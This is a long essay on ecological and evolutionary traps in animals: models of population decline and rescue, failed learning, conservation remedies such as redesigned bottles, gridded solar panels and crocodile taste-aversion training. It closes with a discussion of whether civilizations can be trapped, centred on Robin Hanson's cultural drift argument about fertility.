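The first example can show how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 animals and the trap has room for them all. Of these, 990 always choose the trap, ten always choose the good habitat, and offspring inherit their parents' preference. Each year the first group shrinks to 0.6 of its size and the second grows by a factor of 1.2. After *t* years the population is

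990 × 0.6*ᵗ* + 10 × 1.2*ᵗ*.

The population falls to about 60 in the eighth year, when nearly three quarters of the animals are descendants of the original ten. It then recovers and passes 1,000 again in the twenty-sixth year.

If the population starts with 100 animals, only one of which prefers the good habitat, the curve has the same shape, but its lowest point is six animals. If that one animal dies before it breeds, the population will not recover. A large population therefore takes longer to disappear and is more likely to contain a few animals that prefer the good habitat. In the simulations in *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, larger size and faster growth likewise gave populations more time and made rescue more likely.

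A trap can destroy a population without killing every animal. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, explains that poor adaptation can reduce a previously sustainable population to such low numbers that something unrelated wipes it out. The checkerspots at Schneider's Meadow seem to have had no minority left to start a recovery.

Kokko and Sutherland tested several ways preferences might change. When preferences were inherited and varied widely, natural selection usually saved the population. When they varied half as much, a few populations evolved the new preference in time and did well, while the others died out or remained very small. Selection worked better in short-lived species, which have more generations to adapt. Learning from failed breeding attempts worked better in long-lived species, where fewer breeders are beginners.

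The simplest rule, to prefer the kind of habitat where an animal was born, worked best and always prevented extinction in the simulations. More young come from the better habitat, so more of the next generation prefer it, and no animal has to compare the two. The rule passes on preferences much as inheritance does, and the animals already living in the better habitat supply the variation. This suggests that the rule would fail if no animals lived there when the trap appeared.

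Hale and colleagues found that this rule usually weakened traps but sometimes made them worse. As a real example of how it can mislead, they cite common loons in Wisconsin, which choose lakes like the one where they hatched even when other lakes produce more and healthier young.

### How the trap appeared

*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) compares the effects of spoiling good habitat with those of adding misleading new habitat, using a model of migratory birds whose preferences can evolve.

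Fletcher and colleagues modeled a landscape with room for 1,000 birds. The population multiplied by about 1.07 a year in the best habitat, 1.02 in the moderate habitat, and 0.83 in the trap. In one scenario, the best habitat turned into the trap, and the birds still preferred it at first. In the other, land the birds had not used became a trap that looked like the best habitat, while the original best habitat remained. The two traps were the same size and equally harmful. The researchers followed each population for 100 years after the trap appeared and recorded whether it died out, survived while still preferring the trap, or evolved a better preference.

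The choice rule has the same form as the one in the first worked example. To follow how preferences evolved, Fletcher and colleagues used the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change:

*w̄* Δ*ḡ* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *gᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*gᵢ*).

Here *gᵢ* is the strength of bird *i*'s preference for a habitat, *wᵢ* is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance (Cov) is positive if birds that prefer the habitat leave more successors, and negative when the habitat turns into a trap. The other term is the average (E) difference between parents' preferences and their offspring's, with more weight on parents that leave more successors.

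Populations died out more often when good habitat had become a trap, which the growth rates may explain. A population can hold steady with 29% of its birds in the trap if all the others live in the best habitat, but with less than 11% if only moderate habitat is left.

The first scenario also leaves the landscape as a whole in worse condition, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Fletcher and colleagues therefore ran a second set of simulations in which they made the degraded habitat less harmful, so that average quality was the same in both scenarios. The difference remained but was much smaller, and their statistical measure of how strongly the type of trap affected the outcome fell from about 2,900 to about 200. Most of the original difference therefore came from the amount of good habitat left rather than the way the trap had formed.

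Outcomes depended most on how strongly the birds initially preferred the habitat and how exactly offspring inherited that preference. Some error in inheritance helped, because it produced new preferences for natural selection to act on. Starting population size mattered least. This seems to contradict Kokko and Sutherland, but the birds had 20 years to multiply before the trap appeared, so their starting number was a poor guide to their number by then.

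### Avoiding the trap or learning to live in it

A population can escape a trap by moving away from the bad option or by evolving until that option is no longer bad. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* (Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues, 2022) models both possibilities in parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and eventually kill it. The model was motivated by a small wasp that lays eggs in an invasive fruit fly, where its young usually die because the fly is so resistant.

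The simulated wasps had two inherited traits, their preference between the old host and the new one and whether their young could develop in the old host, the new one or both. Young that could use both hosts developed more slowly. At the start, the wasps' young could survive only in the old host, and the wasps didn't distinguish between the two hosts. Each simulation ran for 1,000 generations.

The wasps consistently evolved the ability to use the new host if it survived failed attacks, but adaptation often stalled if the host died along with the wasp's young, because those attacks killed the hosts that any better-adapted mutant would have needed. Adaptation stalled mostly when wasps found hosts easily and the ability to use both hosts carried a fitness penalty. Kruitwagen and colleagues call this an "evolutionary dead end", though the wasps survived because the old host was still available.

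Preferences were fixed in those simulations. When preferences could evolve too, some wasps began to avoid the new host, which left more of those hosts alive for other wasps to adapt to. Wasps specialized on each host could then coexist. But avoiding the new host helped a wasp only when hosts were quick to find. When searching took a long time, a wasp that turned down a bad host lost too much of its short life looking for a better one, so wasps went on accepting bad hosts.

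### Extinction without a mistake

Evolution can also harm a population. In the 2024 model presented in *Multi‐scale effects of habitat loss and the role of trait evolution*, inherited variation helped a population survive habitat loss that would otherwise have destroyed it. But the animals were already overexploiting their food, and their numbers fell as they evolved to consume it differently.

In the extreme case, adaptation leads to **evolutionary suicide**, which *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks* (2018) defines as the process by which evolution drives a population beyond the conditions in which it can survive. This can happen even when no cue misleads the animals, because each does what gives it the most offspring and together they destroy what they depend on. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, trace the earliest example to a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, in which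 the prey's foraging effort evolves until the prey die out.

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a clear example with consumers that harvest a living resource. The growth rate of a rare type of consumer is

*r* = *esN* − *m* − *cC*,

where *s* is how intensively that type harvests, *N* is the amount of the resource and *C* is the number of consumers, both averaged over time. The other letters stand for how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring (*e*), their ordinary death rate (*m*) and the effect of competition on deaths (*c*). All consumers face the same *N* and *C*. One that harvests a little harder than its neighbors will therefore always have more offspring, however scarce the resource has become, and harvesting intensifies over the generations.

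The resource has its own Allee effect, so it can't sustain itself below a certain level. The consumers and the resource can remain in a stable balance for a long time, but as harvesting intensifies, that balance moves closer to the tipping point beyond which both collapse. When the two meet, the balance disappears and both populations die out suddenly, even though the evolution that led there was gradual. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg notes that populations in such models die out from a relatively high density, so large numbers don't protect them.

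Parvinen and Dieckmann show that this can happen even when natural selection consistently improves a single measure of fitness. If competition between consumers causes no deaths, so that *c* is zero, selection favors whichever consumers can live on the least of the resource. Harvesting still intensifies until both populations die. In this version, large swings in their numbers come before the collapse and could serve as a warning.

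Competition with other species can make much milder selfishness fatal. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues modeled animals that spend some of their energy fighting each other over breeding sites. In one case, a species on its own evolved to spend about 9% of its energy on fighting and lost little by it. When it competed for food with a similar species that didn't fight, it died out before its fighting reached that level.

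Choosing where to live can have the same effect. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, evolution of this choice usually stabilized population sizes but could cause extinction if the Allee effect was strong.

Evidence for evolutionary suicide in nature is limited. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* points out that it appears in many different models but few researchers have looked for it in real populations. A sudden extinction would also leave them little time to find the cause.

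### Rules and plans

The extinctions in the worked examples, the high death rates in Kokko and Sutherland's simulations, and the losses that Hale and colleagues calculated all depend on the animals not changing how they choose. These results are best read as estimates of what happens if nothing corrects the preference in time. In the harvesting model, by contrast, the consumers would have survived if their behavior had stayed the same.

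The animals in these models can't see that their population is shrinking, work out why and warn the others. People sometimes can, but how much that helps depends on the kind of problem. In the worked examples, an animal that understood the trap would do better by leaving it, so accurate information would be enough. In the harvesting model, a consumer that understood the problem would still have fewer offspring if it held back while others didn't, so it would also need a way to make the others hold back. Rankin and colleagues mention moral restraint, often proposed for human cases, and policing, which occurs in some insect societies.

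People also help create the options they choose between, whereas in most of these models an outside change creates the trap and the animals only respond to it. A society that can plan might restore the good habitat, or it might enlarge the trap because so many of its members want to live there. We can't tell from the models which is more likely. Their thresholds of one third and 300 can't be applied to a civilization either, because they follow from the numbers chosen for the examples, and nobody has measured anything equivalent for a civilization.

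## Warning signs and ways out found in animals

Proving that a population is in a trap can take years, and wildlife managers usually have to act sooner. Robertson and Blumstein therefore list symptoms that should make managers suspect a trap. The most common is likely to be a shrinking population.

Behavior should change too. Animals may abandon a habitat or nesting area they used to favor, or make unusual journeys toward lights and buildings. Robertson and Blumstein advise being especially suspicious when a declining species gathers around new man-made objects, crops or other human food supplies. Sometimes the warning sign is that animals carry on as usual in a place that has become dangerous.

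None of this proves there is a trap, because animals often change their behavior when their surroundings change, and the new behavior often helps them. People may also fail to notice what is attracting the animals, such as the polarized light that makes a road look like a pond to some of them.

### Losses in the wrong place

A trap can cause losses far away, because it draws animals out of better habitat. In the earlier example of a trap with room for 100 animals, the population falls from 280 to 200 while the trap still holds 100, so the entire loss is in the good habitat. A manager who counted the animals in both places would probably decide that something was wrong with the good habitat, and might even try to make it more like the trap. Robertson and Blumstein expect this pattern mainly in species that travel widely and around traps that are much more attractive than the alternatives.

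Crowding is a poor guide to habitat quality. Animals compete hardest for the places they find most attractive, so they may be most crowded around a trap. But in species with a strict social order, a few dominant animals may hold large territories in the trap and push the young into better habitat, where they live at higher density. Where the dominant animals live is therefore a better clue to what the species prefers than where most of its members live.

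### Slower recovery as a warning

Some ecologists hope to predict a collapse from population counts alone, without knowing its cause. They mainly look for **critical slowing down**, which *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* defines as a system recovering more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

Suppose a population has a stable size, and a fraction *λ* of any departure from that size remains a year later. If *λ* is 0.5, the effect of a hard winter halves every year. If *λ* is 0.9, it takes between six and seven years to halve. When random shocks with variance *σ*² arrive every year, they pile up, and the variance of the population's size is

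*σ*² / (1 − *λ*²).

The variance of a population's yearly counts is about four times as large when *λ*, the fraction of a disturbance that remains a year later, is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. At the higher value, each year's count also resembles the previous year's more closely. Ecologists therefore look for wider swings in the counts and slower returns to normal as warning signs.

Whether a trap should produce these signals depends on how the population reaches the tipping point. In Kokko and Sutherland's model, the stable population size and the tipping point move closer together as the preferred habitat gets worse, so gradual deterioration should also slow the population's recovery. But many traps appear within a season, when a farmer puts different fish in a pond or a forester sprays a stand of trees. If the population can then no longer sustain itself, it has no stable size to return to and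 shrinks. At Schneider's Meadow, the checkerspots were thriving until the cattle left, so there would have been little for the statistics to detect beforehand.

Even a gradual approach to a tipping point may give no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the usual warning signals can be absent in fairly simple models. Near the tipping point, a population recovers slowly only from certain kinds of disturbance, such as a particular shift in the balance between young and adults. If ordinary shocks don't cause that shift, or the counts don't capture it, the population looks normal.

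The evidence from real populations is mixed too. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports a search for the signals in two forest birds, though they may not have been close to a tipping point. It also notes that different signals in the same study rarely agree, even though many are mathematically related. But Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, fitted a model to growth rates from experiments and found that recovery slowed near a critical temperature.

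These statistics are worth watching, but they can't rule out a trap or show why recovery is slow. It may be better to record something about the animals besides their number. In a laboratory experiment, Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, predicted collapse more accurately when they combined counts with traits such as body size. For a trap, the obvious trait to follow is preference. The checkerspots' preference for plantain rose for more than twenty years before they died out, while their numbers gave no reason for concern.

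### Why experience often fails

Nearly all animals can learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that the mistakes they make in these traps are often very hard to learn from, even for clever animals. To correct a mistake, an animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behavior, and learning can fail at any of these steps.

Animals can miss a cue when people make it harder to detect. In murky water, fathead minnows can't see an unfamiliar predator well enough to learn to avoid it. An animal may also perceive a cue but disregard it because it never used to matter. Some birds time their breeding by the length of the day because a warm winter did not reliably lead to a warm spring in the past. If warmth has since become the better guide, they may still ignore it.

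An animal that avoids a new food that is good for it never discovers its mistake. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) counts such avoidance as a kind of mismatch, as it does the attraction that leads animals into traps. Animals are less willing to try something new if doing so was dangerous for their ancestors, so a species that evolved among poisonous prey will probably avoid new prey even when it is harmless.

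An animal gets no second chance when it approaches something deadly, or when it makes a choice it faces only once, such as where to spawn if it breeds a single time. The review calls these single-opportunity traps. However intelligent it is, an individual can't learn to avoid these traps from its own experience, though it might learn by watching others.

Many animals survive a mistake without experiencing its consequences. A female frog lays her eggs in a pond and leaves. If the pond dries up earlier than it used to, her tadpoles die, but she isn't there to see it and may choose the same kind of pond next year. The source of an illness can be just as hard to trace, because an animal may feel well for some time after catching a disease from a companion. A consequence can also come too quickly for an animal to respond, as when a bear hears a train late. Researchers have therefore tried giving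 bears a separate warning signal that they can learn to connect with trains.

Even an animal that experiences the harm may not adjust. The bad option can be rewarding at first, as the ponds with older fish are for grebes in early spring. Also, if a food source was always unreliable but worth visiting on average, an animal may treat a long run of failures as bad luck and keep coming back.

An animal that does adjust has to apply the lesson broadly enough. The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, can do this with cane toads. After a small toad makes it sick, a quoll may avoid large ones, which carry enough poison to kill it.

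### Learning last year's lesson

The grebes of eastern Poland show that an animal can get through all four steps and still choose badly. In the *Win-stay/lose-switch* study of these ponds, the zoologist Janusz Kloskowski followed marked birds from one year to the next. The grebes usually stayed on a pond that had fed their chicks well, and they moved the next year in 33 of the 40 cases where they had bred on a pond that fed chicks badly.

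They also had good reasons for choosing their new ponds. In 25 of the 33 moves, the new pond had been good the year before, and the researcher often saw birds visit their future pond during or just after the breeding season. But by the next spring, fish farmers had changed the stock in many of the ponds. In 26 of the 33 moves, the birds ended up on a bad pond again.

Meanwhile, 21 of the 40 ponds where the grebes had done badly became good. If all the birds had stayed, just over half would have had a good pond, whereas about a fifth of those that moved got one. Only seven stayed, too few to show whether staying works better. The grebes did notice and react, but their rule depends on ponds keeping much the same quality from year to year, as natural ponds generally do. The farmers changed the stock too fast and too irregularly for that.

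Making cues reliable again, the usual advice for removing a trap, would not be enough for these grebes if they kept relying on last year's information. They would also have to give more weight to what they see this spring and learn that food in early spring can mean hunger later. This is harder than learning which ponds are good because it means changing how they use experience.

### A preference that would not evolve

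If individuals can't learn to escape the trap, natural selection may still change the population's preferences. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) tried to produce this change in the two-spotted spider mite, a tiny plant pest that can produce a new generation in about two weeks.

The researchers used 100 mites from a laboratory stock kept on tomato plants to start twelve populations, four for each of three treatments. In every generation, they placed 100 females from each population on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, and checked where they were a day later. In the first treatment they kept only the females that had chosen tomato, and in the second only those that had chosen cucumber. In the third they kept tomato-choosers one generation and cucumber-choosers the next, so that neither choice was favored for long. They moved the selected females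 to a fresh tomato plant to breed, and repeated the procedure for ten generations.

More mites chose cucumber than tomato throughout the experiment, and none of the treatments clearly changed this. Mortier and Bonte compared a statistical model in which preference stayed constant with one in which it changed over time. They gave the constant model a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, although their scores were close (775.4 and 777.8, where lower is better).

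They also measured how well the mites did on each plant. They first raised a generation on bean leaves to remove any effect of the mother's plant, then put young females on tomato, cucumber or bean and counted their eggs after six days and their nearly mature daughters after twelve. At the start, the mites did about equally well on tomato and cucumber. By the end, they did better on tomato, mainly because they had become worse at living on cucumber. Most still chose cucumber, so they were now in an ecological trap.

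The mites had changed, not the plants, probably because chance had removed some of the genes that helped them live on cucumber while life on tomato preserved the ones they needed there. Even the original stock, which nobody had selected for any preference, had become worse at living on cucumber relative to tomato. A population can therefore fall into a trap even if its options stay the same, by losing the ability to benefit from the one it prefers.

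The failure to evolve is surprising because selection was so strong. In the tomato treatment, a mite that chose cucumber left no offspring. Mortier and Bonte think the most likely explanation is that the mites' inherited preferences barely differed, so selection had nothing to act on. All twelve populations came from the same 100 mites, so if that sample had too little variation, all twelve would have failed. The result shows how a small founding population can fail to adapt, but another sample of mites might have evolved.

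The trap also did not reduce the mites' numbers in this experiment, because the researchers moved every breeding female to tomato regardless of which plant she had chosen. They demonstrated a mismatch between preference and performance. In a field of tomatoes and cucumbers, the mites would have bred on the plant they chose, and a poor choice could have reduced their numbers.

### Why a learned preference is easier to escape

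Part of the mites' preference did depend on experience. When Mortier and Bonte raised some mites on tomato and others on cucumber, the mites raised on tomato went to tomato more often than the others did. They still didn't prefer tomato overall, which suggests that an inherited attraction to cucumber counteracted the effect of their experience. Mortier and Bonte say they would have needed to test mites raised on a third plant to be sure.

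A preference that comes from experience can correct itself, much as the birthplace rule did in Kokko and Sutherland's simulations. A few animals end up on the better plant by accident and have more young, which are more likely to choose that plant themselves.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a female leaves one daughter if she lays her eggs on the worse plant and two if she lays them on the better one, and that at first every female has grown up on the worse plant. If preference is inherited and only 10% of females in each generation choose the better plant, 18% of every later generation grow up on it. If instead 10% of females raised on the worse plant choose the better one, but 60% of those raised on the better plant do, the share growing up on the better plant is again 18% in the next generation, but then rises to 32%, 41%, 47% and 50% over the following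 four.

This works only if some animals stray from the worse plant and the population lasts until enough of them have grown up on the better one.

An inherited preference can also change, as it did in the checkerspots, but only if some animals already carry a different one. Mortier and Bonte therefore recommend keeping endangered populations large, so they hold more variation, or protecting the habitat the animals already prefer.

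### Beer bottles and jewel beetles

When animals can't correct a mistake, people may be able to remove whatever is misleading them. In a famous example from the 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles discarded beside roads in Western Australia. The bottles were squat and brown, like an enormous female, and small bumps around the base reflected light much as her dimpled wing cases do.

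Gwynne and Rentz placed four bottles on open ground. According to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two had attracted beetles within half an hour. The researchers saw six males climb onto the bottles, and each stayed until they removed it. One beetle held on while ants bit its genitals.

It is uncertain whether the brewery redesigned its bottle to save the beetles, though the story is usually told that way. Robertson and Blumstein report that the manufacturer eliminated the trap by removing the bumps, and WGBH adds that beer companies did this because they had learned of the harm. But in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Rentz, who discovered the trap with Gwynne, says that Gwynne wrote to the brewery and never got an answer, though the bottles they found later lacked the bumps. Gwynne had heard that the brewery acted because of their research,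 but could not verify it.

The species also probably did not need saving. Biologists did not think the bottles threatened its survival, because most of the bush had no bottles in it (Mitchell, 2016, *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*). None of these accounts includes beetle counts from before and after the redesign.

The beetles' preference survived. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment, including traffic cones and vests. The old bottles had become scarce by then, and Mitchell reports that newer ones were mostly darker as well as smoother. Changing the bottle removed one misleading object but left the beetles vulnerable to the next one people made.

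### Safer panels and darker beaches

Researchers have more carefully tested changing the cue on solar panels, where aquatic insects lay eggs that can't hatch. The Michigan State University release *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010) describes how white grids break up the polarized reflection that insects mistake for water. Robertson and Blumstein report that the grid hid the cue almost completely from three families of insects. Horseflies landed 8.7 times as often on a plain black panel as on one with a grid, according to a summary by the environmental news site Enviweb.

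The grid in that experiment reduced the panel's performance by about 1.8% by covering part of it. Lines between 1 and 5 mm wide can be effective, so the loss can be small, but the owner of a solar farm still has to give up some electricity to protect insects. A textured coating may avoid this problem. According to *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, a good surface texture reflects little sunlight and lets the panel absorb more. Low reflection would then help both the owner and the insects, which makes people much more likely to use the coating.

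Enviweb points out that the grid experiment measured how many insects the panels attracted but did not track the insects' reproduction. The insects that turned away from the panels may have found water, but nobody checked.

The evidence from sea turtles is on a much larger scale but harder to interpret. Hatchlings find the ocean at night by heading toward its glow, but building lights lead them inland. In Florida, conservation officials have promoted shaded lamps and longer wavelengths that turtles can't see. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted their recommendations, and a power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein report that these and other conservation efforts led to a hundredfold increase in green turtle nests.

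The change in lighting can't explain all of the increase in nests. Green turtles take decades to mature, so hatchlings saved since the early 2000s could not have produced most of the nests biologists had counted by 2014. Darker beaches may have helped more directly, because females avoid nesting on lit ones. The original lamps had made good beaches seem unsuitable to females, as well as leading hatchlings in the wrong direction.

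### Leaving the preference alone

Managers can also leave the cue as it is and reduce the harm. Young African penguins swim to areas of cold, plankton-rich water, where they used to find sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has removed most of these fish, but the penguins still go there. In South Africa, experimental bans on fishing improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised the annual population growth rate by up to one percentage point. The population had been shrinking by 5.6% a year since 1978, so this would slow the decline without stopping it. The bans helped chicks, but the trap affects penguins that have already left the colony, so the bans seem to have made up for some of the trap's losses without making it much safer.

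Another approach is to block access to the trap. Some endangered beetles lay their eggs in timber that loggers have left in the forest, and sawmills later kill the young. Robertson and Blumstein cite an estimate that storing the timber centrally, out of reach of most egg-laying females, would raise the beetles' reproductive success by 5–23%. This only works if the females can lay their eggs somewhere else.

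Robertson and Blumstein suggest putting nets over the bad ponds to keep grebes out. Some good ponds had no grebes each year, so the birds would have had somewhere else to go. But the farmers rotate their fish, so someone would have to move the nets whenever a pond changed, or they would eventually keep grebes away from good food.

Sometimes it is easier to make the better option more attractive, as with the mayflies that lay their eggs on lamp-lit bridges. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that even a fairly weak torch could attract mayflies beneath the brighter bridge lamps, and proposes a row of small lamps just above the water. The mayflies are still drawn to artificial light, but Robertson and Blumstein report that lamps at the base of a bridge keep them near the river, where they lay their eggs successfully.

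### Teaching crocodiles to avoid toads

Cane toads are so poisonous that a freshwater crocodile is likely to die after eating a single adult. People introduced the toads to Australia in 1935 to control pests, and all efforts to stop their spread across the tropical north have failed. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) proposed that when people can't realistically remove an invader, they should look for ways to help native species live with it. For the crocodiles, that meant giving them a chance to survive the mistake of eating a toad.

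In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) removed the poisonous parts from dead toads and injected the carcasses with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They hung the baits just above the water in gorges and waterholes in north-western Australia and replaced them daily for five days. On the first and last days, they also hung pieces of chicken beside the toads.

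Across all the sites, crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. Comparing toad with chicken helps show whether they had learned to avoid toads or were just full. At one isolated waterhole, the share of toad baits they took fell from 96% to 26%, while the share of chicken fell only from 92% to 76%, so reduced hunger explains only a small part of the drop for toads.

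The evidence that training saved lives comes mainly from Danggu Geikie Gorge. Toads reached it in 2019, and rangers found 60 dead crocodiles that year and 63 the next, about a third of the local population each year. The researchers put out baits in 2021. After the trial, rangers found three more dead crocodiles that season and 21 the following year, or about 11% of the population. At a nearby site without baits, 20% of the crocodiles died in 2020, 40% in 2021 and 36% in 2022.

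Ward-Fear and colleagues calculate that deaths fell by 95% immediately after baiting. This probably overstates the effect, because it compares the end of one season with whole earlier years. Rangers had found only nine dead crocodiles in 2021 before the trial finished, so deaths may already have been falling, perhaps because many of the crocodiles most inclined to eat toads had died. At the site without baits, deaths stayed at eight in each of the last two years, which makes that explanation less likely, but the site was small. The researchers also couldn't identify individual crocodiles on camera, so they don't know whether the ones that took baits were the ones that survived.

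Even so, the evidence that crocodiles learned is strong, and some protection seems likely, though it may need renewing. When the team returned to Windjana Gorge a year later, crocodiles took many baits at first but stopped sooner than they had the year before. Some had probably forgotten the lesson and learned it again quickly. The number of baits taken fell more slowly where untrained crocodiles could swim in.

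Trials with goannas, large Australian monitor lizards, show that training with a safe version of a mistake works best when that version closely resembles the dangerous one. Ward-Fear et al. (2016) found that goannas trained with live young toads survived longer than untrained ones, while training with sausages protected them less in the wild. Conservation Evidence, which summarizes conservation trials, describes a field test in which training with live toads improved survival at only one of two sites.

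### Conditions for escape

In this list, "observed" means biologists recorded something in the field without arranging it, "experimental" means people changed something to see what would happen, and "modeled" means the evidence comes from calculations or simulations. None of the conditions guarantees an escape.

| Condition | Evidence | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Some animals, there or nearby, still use the old option | Observed | Checkerspots at Rabbit Meadow returned to lousewort |
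| Inherited preferences vary enough for selection to change them | Modeled | Selection usually saved Kokko and Sutherland's simulated populations when preferences varied widely |
| Some animals reach the better option by chance, and their young learn to prefer it | Modeled | The birthplace rule prevented extinction; the mite experiment confirms only that experience affects choice |
| The population lasts until its preferences change | Modeled | Larger populations had more time for evolutionary rescue |
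| Animals survive the mistake and soon feel its effects | Experimental | Crocodiles learned to refuse toad baits |
| Conditions stay the same long enough for a lesson to be useful | Observed, in a case where they did not | Grebes moved to ponds that had been good the year before |
| People remove or disguise the misleading cue | Experimental | White grids made solar panels less attractive to insects |
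| A better option is within reach and attracts the animals | Experimental | Low lamps kept mayflies near the river |
| People reduce the losses while the preference remains | Experimental, with a partial effect | Fishing bans slowed the decline of African penguins |

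## What would count as a trap for a civilization

For an animal, escaping a trap means surviving and leaving descendants. People want other things as well, so two observers can agree on every fact about a society and still disagree about whether it is trapped. Anyone who says it is trapped needs a standard of success, and there are three main candidates. A civilization might succeed by lasting and reproducing itself, by giving its people good lives, or by living in a way that its people would endorse if they were well informed and thought carefully about it.

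Low fertility shows how much the choice of standard matters. Where few children die, a population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average. If they have 1.4, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, and the great-grandchildren's generation is about 30% the size of the first. A society that continues like this is failing by the standard of persistence, even though its people may be healthy, happy and sure that they want small families.

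### Persistence and reproduction

The best argument for using persistence as the standard is that a civilization must survive to achieve any other goal. Persistence is also fairly easy to measure, and it is so close to biological fitness that research on animals would apply almost directly.

But a larger or longer-lasting population isn't obviously a better one. Desmond (2023) points out in *Future Human Success* that climate change and the depletion of ecosystems make population size and ecological dominance look like poor measures of success. More people consuming more resources seems neither desirable nor sustainable. A society could also last a very long time while its members are miserable.

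The economist Robin Hanson argues that modern societies are heading for failure by this standard. In *Our Big Oops*, he starts from the idea that cultures evolve by natural selection. People copy the behavior of those around them, and groups with useful customs grow while groups with harmful ones shrink or disappear. Hanson argues that this process works only if cultures are varied enough, and selection between them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in the world and random changes in the customs themselves. He calls its failure **cultural drift**.

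Hanson thinks cultural evolution worked well in 1700. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each, living close to the edge of survival. Neighbors soon absorbed any culture that adopted a harmful custom. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, and people mostly tried to do what their parents had done.

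All of this has since changed. Governments merged the villages into nations, and the elites of those nations have become very alike. Rich, healthy and peaceful cultures rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, so customs have to adapt much faster. Since about 1900, reformers have set out to change culture, usually for reasons that Hanson thinks have little to do with survival.

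A made-up example shows why variety matters so much to him. Suppose every culture has a one in ten chance per century of adopting a custom that will eventually destroy it. Among 100,000 independent cultures, about 10,000 fail each century, and their neighbors take over the land. If there is only one culture, it has a 65% chance of adopting such a custom within a thousand years, and nobody is left to take over. Similarly, the checkerspots at Rabbit Meadow had neighbors that still used the old plant, while those at Schneider's Meadow didn't.

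Hanson worries about shared norms, not culture in general. One company can try a new technology while the others wait to see what happens, so technology and business practice still improve quickly. It is much harder to experiment with norms that people enforce on each other. Hanson's example is organ donation, where only Iran departs from the rules other countries share. If those rules are a mistake, there is little to compare them with.

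He came to this theory by thinking about fertility. About half a dozen cultural trends seem to be reducing births, and he was puzzled that so many pushed in the same direction. He thinks they do because the process that used to correct such trends has broken down. People still copy the most prestigious members of their society, but prestige is no longer associated with having descendants. Prestige would then be like a cue that animals still follow after it has stopped working.

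If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would eventually replace today's dominant culture, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says they would dominate in another couple of centuries if they kept doubling every 20 years. It would take a little longer than that, because at that rate they would number about 410 million after 200 years and 13 billion after 300. Every generation would also have to keep having large families and living apart from everyone else.

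### How strong the drift argument is

Births have fallen in many countries with very different traditions. This puzzle led Hanson to his theory, but it also counts against part of it, because random drift should push different cultures in different directions. Hanson answers that these countries now share an elite culture. He also argues that some drift is predictable, because people who no longer face famine and war return to the habits of their foraging ancestors, with more leisure and travel and less religion and self-control. Both answers are possible, but longer schooling, city life and contraception could also lower births everywhere without any breakdown in cultural evolution, and none of his evidence rules this out.

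The prediction that innovation will end is weaker still. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay by Hanson's interviewer, traces it to a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were "not a forecast". Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that universities and similar institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson concedes that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt has become harder to defend because AI systems already do some research. But AI would not correct the drift in values, which is the more basic part of his argument.

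A more fundamental objection is that a value isn't mistaken just because it reduces reproduction. Someone who has one child, or none, in order to study or to look after a parent may be choosing very well. Evolution has no goals, and people have no duty to it to leave descendants.

Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who hopes to achieve something through their distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good answer to people with that hope, but it makes persistence a means, so how much of it people need depends on what they want to achieve. A couple who want to raise one child well lose nothing if their lineage later dies out. Someone who wants scientific inquiry to last another thousand years needs people to carry it on, but those people can be someone else's descendants, because ideas also spread through teaching.

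In *You Are Not Your Values*, Hanson adds that people can replace their values. If they became convinced that a broken process had given them harmful values, they might look for better ones. That seems right, but they would have to judge the new values by some of their existing ones, which the same process might also have damaged.

Hanson also cares about more than persistence. He describes the Amish and Haredim as good, reliable people, but says they don't value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in his own culture. If persistence were all that mattered, their success would be a good outcome for humanity. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out a circularity in Hanson's position, since he wants to restore natural selection to save things that natural selection might remove.

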